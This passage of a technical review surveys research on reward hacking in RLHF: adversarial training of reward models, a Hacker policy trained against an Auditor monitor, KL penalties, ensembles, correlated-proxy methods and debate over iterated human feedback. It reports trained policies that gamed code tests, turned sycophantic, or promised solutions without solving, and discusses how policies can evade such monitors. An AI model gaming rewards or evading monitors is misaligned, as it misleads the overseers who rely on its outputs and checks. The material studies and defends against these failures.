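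The tests were much harder. The researchers took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and edited the bad answers until one outscored the good one. The search considered up to 256 candidates at each step and could continue for 512 steps. These are the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

| Attack | Part of training? | Success before training | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
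| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors and word swaps | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Substitutions proposed by a language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

(A failed attack counts as 512 edits. For inserted sentences, any increase in the score counts as a success.)

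Adversarial training made the reward model harder to fool, but a strong search still fooled it nearly two thirds of the time using the kinds of edit included in training. The search almost always succeeded when it used substitutions proposed by a language model, which training had left out. Tamber and colleagues also warned that testing with weaker searches can make a model look much more robust than it is.

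They then used their reward models to train Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The policies trained with robust reward models stayed closer to their starting point. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies. With a weak KL penalty, it chose the policy trained with the robust reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small. Both policies beat the original Llama model by a wider margin than separated them from each other.

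The rule that a damaged answer should score lower than the original is almost certainly right, since random typing errors rarely improve an answer. But the rule only covers comparisons between an answer and a worse copy of it. Although a reward model can learn from these comparisons to ignore an irrelevant sentence, it can't learn from them that a confident, well-written false answer is worse than a clumsy true one.

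### Checking against a known solution

Mathematics offers better labels, because a program can often check whether a step is right. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used such checks to train a reward model that scores each step of a solution. A second model, the Generator, rewrote correct steps from known solutions. It earned 1 point if the new step was wrong and the reward model marked it correct, earned nothing if the reward model marked it wrong, and lost 1 if the new step was still correct. The reward model earned 1 point for each correct judgment and lost 1 for each wrong one. Both models had 8 billion parameters.

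Automatic checks determined whether a step was wrong by comparing it with the original for algebraic equivalence, numerical results, units and other properties. They also required the new step to be fairly similar to the original in wording and length, so the Generator couldn't just write nonsense.

The Generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, it at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it did every calculation correctly, but took a plain average of two probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. So that the reward model would still detect the easier errors, the researchers drew some of its training examples from earlier versions of the Generator.

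The most relevant test used the reward model to train a policy, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 58.6%. Training with a reward model built without an attacker gave 51.6%, and rewarding only correct final answers gave 48.2%. Answers were graded against answer keys, so no human or AI judge was needed. The advantage was less consistent when the reward model only helped other models choose between steps. With its help, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored 89.4% on OlympiadBench, compared with 84.3% using the reward model built without an attacker. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, it scored 0.2 points lower than with that model.

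Even with good labels, the reward model learned only about the errors that its attacker, the Generator, made. It often accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking the theorem's conditions, and the researchers suspected that the Generator had trouble producing such errors. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to promise to solve the problem without solving it. The training wouldn't cover that response either, since it isn't a slightly altered version of a correct step.

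### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model as it was and trained a detector to go with it. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores without being caught. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The two train against each other. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

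$$R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. On average, the Auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, an answer with the first estimate keeps 79% of its score, and one with the second keeps about 4%. (This works only if scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

The Auditor needs labelled examples too. The genuine ones are human-preferred answers from the original data. The Hacker's answers count as exploits if they score far higher than the preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way, as measured in the reward model's activations. Multiplying these two measures gives a suspicion score. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4. The Hacker's lead over the preferred answer is then twice the preferred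 answer's lead over the rejected one. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same direction as the preferred answer does, with an alignment of 0.9, its suspicion score is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. With an alignment of 0.1, the suspicion score is 1.8.

Under such a rule, an answer that really was much better than the human-preferred one might look suspicious. The researchers tested the Auditor on genuine answers from the preference data, so the test doesn't show how it treats answers better than those. However, the final policies lost little or no usefulness, which suggests that the problem wasn't severe at this scale.

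The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
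| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The row for the retrained reward model is the most informative about the agenda's proposal, because that model received plain adversarial training with the same attacks. Retraining achieved about four fifths of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and nearly two thirds of its reduction in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues think the Auditor did better because it checks every answer during training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers repair only once. The Auditor may also have done better because it uses information that the score discards. Exploits and genuine answers with similarly high scores had clearly different activations.

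Exploits carried over from one task to another. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained on sycophancy gamed code 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%. Defences also carried over, but unevenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. But the sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Training an Auditor on known exploits may therefore protect against similar ones, but much less against other kinds.

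Most of these measurements came from benchmarks and OpenAI models. GPT-4 judged which programs gamed their tests, and GPT-4o compared answers with those of the starting policy. Held-out tests measured whether the programs worked.

### Did anyone attack the finished models?

A defence that stops the attacks used to build it may fail against new ones. This has happened repeatedly in image research. The previous attempts differ in how thoroughly they were tested against new attacks.

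| Method | What labelled an answer as bad | What judged the trained policies | Attack on the finished defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM | A second reward model | A gold model, two language models and a reward model | A new attacker of the same kind |
| Combined training | The rule that damage never helps | A language model | A much longer search, and an unfamiliar type of edit |
| Process reward model | Automatic checks against a known solution | Answer keys | None in the main experiments |
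| Auditor | High scores with unusual activations | Benchmarks, program tests and language models | None in the main experiments |

People judged only Adv-RM's attacks, not any of the trained policies. Only Tamber and colleagues used a clearly stronger attack, and it usually succeeded. None of the four trained a new attacking policy with a different objective or a much larger budget.

Such a test would be especially useful for the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can stay frozen because ordinary training puts milder pressure on it than a Hacker trained to evade it. But the policy's reward goes up when the Auditor's estimate does, so the Auditor has become part of the proxy. In their experiments, a Hacker trained directly on the combined reward found fewer exploits than the usual Hacker, because good answers also earned that reward. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't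 come from a long training run against the finished Auditor.

Go is a useful test of repeated attacks and retraining because the rules decide who has won, so every label is correct. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences after FAR.AI's adversary defeated KataGo: training on hand-built positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained against them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one, which exploits KataGo's poor judgement of circular groups of stones. Even with correct labels and many rounds, the programs learned to resist particular attacks without fully correcting the underlying mistake.

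This is evidence against the idea that a few rounds of adversarial training will make a reward model robust in the agenda's sense. Adv-RM stopped after two rounds because its own attack no longer worked, but the defended Go programs had also beaten the attacks they were trained on.

Unlike a Go program, a reward model only has to withstand the optimization that its developer applies, because the developer also runs the policy's training and decides when to stop it. Adversarial training is therefore useful if it lets a policy improve for two or three times as many steps, even if a dedicated attacker could still break the reward model quickly. The benefit shrinks as developers train for longer or start from policies that are better at finding errors.

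### Does robustness improve with scale?

Larger reward models resisted ordinary optimization better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but size seems to give little protection against a dedicated attacker. Adv-RM's attacker had 8 billion parameters, and people confirmed 79% of its attacks on a reward model more than 40 times its size.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied the question more systematically, using language models that classify text. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computing power. Using more computing power for attacks steadily raised their success rate, even against adversarially trained models. At every size studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders,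 although the trend suggested that much larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage. Reward models are closely related to text classifiers, so these trends are probably relevant, but nobody has measured them for reward models under reinforcement learning.

The attacker's size may also matter. Juneja and colleagues tried models with 8 and 13 billion parameters as both the attacker (the Generator) and the reward model. Enlarging both raised average accuracy by about 3.8 points, and enlarging the Generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. This fits the failure with theorems, where the reward model didn't learn about some errors because the attacker wasn't inventive enough to produce them. If the result holds more widely, developers should spend much of their budget on the attacker.

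### Does robustness still cost accuracy?

Adversarial training made image classifiers much less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the reward models described here lost almost no accuracy. Adv-RM's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Tamber and colleagues' combined training lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%, but slightly improved the model's fit to held-out comparisons. It also raised the accuracy of their search models.

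Robustness can even come with large performance gains. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, changed the training penalty to discourage extreme scores, without using an attacker. Their 8-billion-parameter reward models beat the best other models of that size by more than 5% at predicting complex preferences. A policy trained with one of them wrote answers 40% shorter and won 7% more of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge.

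The difference may arise because reward models for text have more errors that developers can correct without reducing accuracy. Rewarding typing errors or irrelevant sentences doesn't make a reward model more accurate, whereas a classifier may rely on faint pixel patterns that help it recognize ordinary photographs. These reward models may also have lost little accuracy because they gained little robustness. The image classifiers often withstood strong attacks within their limits, while most of the long searches still succeeded against the combined reward model.

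Several experiments suggest that stronger adversarial training again worsens ordinary performance. Beigi and colleagues made the Hacker more adversarial by doubling the weight its training placed on evading the Auditor. The final policy's sycophancy fell from 36.4% to 34.9%, but its helpfulness score fell from 78.6 to 73.9, and it solved fewer programming problems. The reward model from Tamber and colleagues' strongest adversarial training fitted held-out comparisons worse than one trained without it, though policies trained on that reward model still beat those trained on the ordinary one. In one of Dann and colleagues' control tasks, a swinging pendulum, the min-max method cut the error in the most sensitive situations by more than half but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, because a network with limited capacity had to give up some accuracy where it mattered less.

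Adv-RM with two rounds took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, and each further round would require training another attacker.

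## Can the optimizer be restrained instead?

Adversarial training is meant to remove a reward model's errors. Developers can instead leave the errors in place and keep the policy from reaching them, which appeals to those who doubt that a reward model can be made robust. Such methods require an assumption about the size or location of the errors, because a restraint unrelated to them would block good changes to the policy as readily as bad ones.

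### The KL penalty

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tested it by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with penalties of different strengths. At any given divergence, the penalty had no measurable effect on the gold reward. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. Penalized policies did reach higher proxy scores at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs.

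They cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, and they couldn't explain why this seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy.

A KL penalty penalizes an excellent answer as heavily as an exploit if the starting policy was equally unlikely to write either. It can therefore help only if errors get worse with distance from the starting policy and the developer knows where to stop. The curves of Gao and colleagues suggest that errors do get worse with distance on average. Knowing where to stop is harder, because only the gold reward shows the peak. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,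 but this gives only the rate of growth, not the budget itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that developers want a policy to diverge from the starting policy wherever they can be confident that it will improve.

### Several reward models instead of one

Disagreement between reward models is one sign that a score may be wrong. If five models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will probably get ordinary scores from the other four. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried two cautious ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of such an ensemble. One takes the lowest score,

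$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_i R_i(x,y),$$

and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$R_{\mathrm{var}}(x,y) = \bar R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(R_i(x,y) - \bar R(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Suppose five reward models score a good answer 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and score an exploit 6, 1, 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The exploit has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 1.8 against 1. The good answer also wins under the variance penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 (the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues), it scores 1.99 and the exploit scores about 0.4. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. If all five overrate it by similar amounts, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty helps.

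Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they saw no overoptimization with either cautious rule. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with single reward models when trained on clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Plain averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

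Reinforcement learning was harder to restrain. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the policy ended up considerably worse. So a KL penalty may help more with an ensemble than it did in the 2022 experiment.

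The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. To find out how much sharing a pretrained model matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

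On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But two models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different candidates out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's answers. Models that shared pretraining with a given model scored its top choices much higher than other models did, and this gap persisted at larger sizes. The comparisons evidently don't settle how a model should score unfamiliar answers, and those scores seem to depend heavily on what it learned in pretraining. Models that share pretraining therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

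Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models generalized better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single reward models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became too short, those optimized for quality became too wordy, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. The members of each ensemble shared these errors, presumably because they had all learned from the same comparisons. Adv-RM misses shared errors for the same reason.

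Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so one reward model's scores may all be ten points lower than another's. The lowest score will then always come from the first model, whatever the second has learned. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Varied pretraining takes a lot of compute, and some later work used ensembles whose members vary less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output layers reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. This saves a great deal of memory, but the three outputs share nearly all their weights, so they are unlikely to disagree when an error comes from those shared weights.

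### Pessimism about rare answers

In the theory of learning from fixed data, pessimism means treating an option as poor when there is little evidence about it. Ensembles measure this lack of evidence by how much their models disagree. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used rarity instead, which requires only one reward model. They assumed that the reward model is accurate on average over answers generated by the starting policy $\rho$, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, but set no limit on its error for any single answer.

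The average error on another policy's answers then depends on how far that policy shifts its probability towards rare answers. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average, over the answers that $\pi$ gives, of the ratio between their probability under $\pi$ and under $\rho$. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. A policy that drops the worse half of the starting policy's answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a $C$ of 2, so its average error is at most 1.4 times $\varepsilon$. A policy that always gives an answer the starting policy gave once in 10,000 attempts has a $C$ of 10,000, and its error may be 100 times $\varepsilon$.

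For best-of-*n*, Huang and colleagues found that the shortfall from a good comparison policy has one part that shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, because the sample is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the reward model overrates. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants, the growing part is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. They also constructed cases in which best-of-*n* actually loses this much.

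Their alternative draws answers from the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \rho(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. In practice the procedure samples *n* answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the sample, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to the last factor in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts.

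This distribution is the best trade-off between score and penalty when the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which is based on $C$, instead of the KL divergence. An answer's weight then grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. Suppose every ordinary answer scores 0, one bad answer scores 1 by mistake, and the starting policy writes the bad answer once in a million attempts. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the bad answer about 2.2% of the time under a KL penalty and 11 times in a million under a chi-squared penalty.

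With the right $\beta$, the shortfall is on the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $C$ is now computed for the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues proved that no method using the same information can do better in general. For any fixed $\beta$, performance also stays above a floor, however many answers the procedure samples. But the best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

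In experiments, the cautious method mainly protected against poor reward models. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 answers per question, best-of-*n* under a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model of 7 billion parameters, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-*n* and 12.4% for the cautious method. On harder competition problems with the same 7-billion-parameter model, the cautious method did better than best-of-*n*, 26.7% against 21.7%. Many differences were not statistically significant, and these figures use the best $\beta$ the researchers found.

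The theory applies to errors that occur mostly in rare answers. A preference for length also affects common answers, so it increases $\varepsilon$, and caution about rare answers does little to correct the preference.

### Proxies that correlate with the truth

The stronger claim of 2022 required the proxy's error to stay within some limit on every output the optimizer can reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, rejected definitions of this kind because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They argued that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal under behaviour they can imagine. Their definition therefore requires only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward ($r > 0$) over the situations and actions that occur under some base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward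 hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few automated cars merge among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy includes average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A policy trained on the proxy learned to block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in normal driving didn't reveal the problem.

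Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much a policy improves the true reward. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be its improvements over the base policy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, equal to $C - 1$. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. If the divergence is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If the policy needed a divergence of 4 for the same gain, the limit is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

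The divergence in this formula covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy rewarded low costs, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the differences accumulated until the patient's blood glucose was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone, like the KL penalty in RLHF, would have stayed small. The two kinds of divergence are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ once a model uses tools or holds long conversations.

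Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), penalizes this broader divergence. In the insulin simulation, the base policy's true reward was about −73,000, and training on the proxy without restraint lowered it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,000, no better than the base policy, while ORPO gave −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training on the true reward. With a language model, the median true reward started at 16.4 and rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and only 16.9 with a chi-squared one. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice.

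### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, kept this definition but changed the training objective. Many true rewards are compatible with a given proxy and correlation, so they used a max-min method to search for the policy with the best worst-case performance across those rewards.

An example with invented numbers shows the drawback of this caution. High speeds and short journeys usually go together, so the designers of the automated cars can't tell which one people want. The cars have three options.

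| Action | Value if people want speed | Value if people want short journeys | Expected value if speed is 90% likely | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive as people do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth the merging | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Block the slip road | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |

Maximizing expected value means blocking the slip road. Under max-min, the optimizer smooths the merging instead, giving up 4.1 points of expected value to avoid a possible loss of 20. It would do the same even if the designers were 99% sure about speed, because max-min doesn't take into account how likely each candidate is.

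The full problem has infinitely many candidates. Liu and colleagues wrote it as

$$\max_\pi \;\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, along with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. The inner problem turns out to have an exact solution. Measured in standard deviations, any reward in $\mathcal{R}$ equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst remainder is low in the situations that the policy reaches more often than the base policy did, beyond what the proxy accounts for. If $p$ is the policy's average proxy score, the problem becomes

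$$\max_\pi \;\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

So training against an imaginary adversary amounts to another penalty on divergence. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 from the earlier formula. The two formulas differ more when the policy has changed only in ways that raise the proxy, because $p^2$ is then close to $\chi^2$.

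Liu and colleagues compared max-min with ORPO in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The table gives the true reward on each environment's own scale, and the worst-case reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Higher is better for both.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward: base policy | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
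| Motorway merging | Rewards speed in place of journey time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin treatment (true reward in thousands) | Counts cost instead of health risk | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
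| RLHF | Comes from a much smaller reward model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min had the better worst case in all five environments, but its true reward was higher in only two. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO did worse than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition that motivated ORPO. The worst-case scores favour max-min partly because they report the quantity it was trained to maximize. They also leave out situations the base policy never reached, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

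A fairer test used 1,000 random rewards compatible with the proxy at each of several correlations. In the motorway and pandemic environments, max-min had a higher average reward than ORPO and varied less over a wide range of correlations. The RLHF comparison also included an ensemble of reward models, which reached a true reward of 16.12, barely above that of the base policy.

A worst case of −5.3 million standard deviations probably doesn't correspond to any goal anyone would have. To exclude such rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried a version limited to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Its true reward was −675 on the motorway, nearly as good as ORPO's, and −9.9 in the pandemic, better than either other method. Developers can also see which weights would hurt the policy most. But this version lost much of its advantage in worst-case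 tests where the true reward used a feature missing from the proxy, such as political cost.

The greatest practical difficulty is that developers have to choose the correlation $r$, and a bad choice may do more harm than keeping the base policy. In the tomato environment, training with $r$ at 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but 0.7 gave 0.16, far below the base policy. In the motorway environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy, out of values from 0.1 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by the worst-case reward, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and suggested starting with a moderate value.

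### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Another option is to let training run and raise an alarm when the policy starts to behave strangely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which introduced several of these environments, proposed this as an anomaly detection task in which a detector uses a trusted policy to decide whether a new one is behaving abnormally. The detector doesn't need an estimate of how large the proxy's errors are, but it works only if exploiting them looks different from trusted behaviour and the detector compares the right things. In the insulin simulation, the two policies' doses looked much alike, and only the patient's glucose levels showed the damage.

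A new policy may also look unusual because it is better. The successful insulin policies must have differed from the base policy to improve on it so much. Developers can therefore use an alarm to decide where to look, but they need another way to judge what they find.

ORPO and max-min contain a detector of this general kind. Both train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code had barely trained. On the motorway its loss stayed at about 1.4, the same as for a network that assigns every case a 50% probability. With much longer training the loss fell to about 0.2, and ORPO's policy spent roughly half as much time in situations that the base policy never reached. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the discriminators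 found no such situations, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the networks had missed them.

The discriminator's output is part of the reward, like the Auditor's estimate, so training favours unfamiliar situations that the discriminator mistakes for familiar ones. Restraining the optimizer this way reduces the need for a robust reward model but requires a robust discriminator.

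## Is a robust reward model needed at all?

Developers can let the policy find a reward model's errors, ask people to judge the resulting answers, and refit the reward model, instead of removing the errors in advance or restraining the policy. Some researchers think this makes poor robustness more of an expense than a danger. Others object to the whole design and would rather build an AI that doesn't seek high grades.

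### Fresh feedback

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic updated the reward models and policies for an early assistant about once a week with fresh human judgements. If the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears among the answers people judge next, and the next reward model can learn that they dislike it.

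In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that this practice removes most of the need for a robust reward model. He was commenting on FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which had warned that a main system will exploit the helper models that train it. Greenblatt accepted that any particular reward model will fail under enough optimization. But he argued that each round of human feedback only has to support a little more optimization before the next, so the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers the current policy gives. A less robust reward model needs correcting more often, so on this view poor robustness is a form of poor sample efficiency, meaning that training needs more human feedback to get the same result. Greenblatt expected sample efficiency to keep improving, because larger models seemed to need less feedback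 and companies have a commercial reason to reduce the cost.

His claim fits the earlier calculation for a policy with a KL budget, where only average errors on the policies within the budget mattered. As the policy changes, refitting the reward model shifts the region where the model is accurate to follow it.

Greenblatt stated two important limits to his argument. First, people must recognize a bad answer when they see one, so the human judges have to be robust even if the reward model isn't. Second, he assumed low stakes, where no single answer does irreparable harm. If one bad action could be catastrophic, correcting the system afterward would be too late. For that case, he thought it would be valuable to have a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score, because developers could use it to filter the finished system's outputs.

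In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, wrote that much of the older work on alignment is necessary only if RLHF needs a prohibitive amount of feedback. He added that finding out whether RLHF has fundamental difficulties would help researchers choose what to work on.

### How much do extra rounds help?

Gao and colleagues included a short calculation about repeated feedback in their 2022 paper. It starts from their formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and refit the reward model after each one. If every round behaves like a fresh start, the total gold reward is

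$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) \;+\; \beta d\log k.$$

Splitting the training therefore adds $\beta d \log k$, which offsets the losses from $\beta$ but not the reduction in $\alpha$ that noise seems to cause.

The table uses invented values, with $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.5 and a total distance of 8.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward per round | Total gold reward |
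| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.23 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 5.23 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

Covering the whole distance in one round leaves the policy slightly worse than it started, while two rounds give a clear gain. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.8 points. If noise had lowered $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 1, every row would be 4 points lower, however often the developers refitted the reward model.

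This calculation optimistically assumes that the square roots of the divergences add up from round to round, which may be true if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, but isn't true in general. It also assumes that every refitted reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, and that improvements stay as easy to find. The formula fails for very short rounds, because it predicts unlimited gold reward if there are enough of them. The calculation supports Greenblatt's claim that regular correction can hold off overoptimization, but it doesn't estimate how many human labels each round would need.

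Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied to Greenblatt that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he worried that the number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem instead of linearly. Suppose, to invent an example, that a reward model overrates 20 stylistic tricks, which a policy can use in any combination. Twenty corrections are enough if correcting a trick once fixes it everywhere, but it takes about a million if every combination needs its own correction. If the number does grow exponentially, Gleave said, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people grade the policy directly.

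He also regarded RLHF as an implicit kind of adversarial training, and saw no reason why it should do better than the explicit kind, which had left models vulnerable. The FAR.AI post points out that language-model developers had often refitted their reward models during training but still needed a KL penalty, because the reward models still gave high scores to gibberish.

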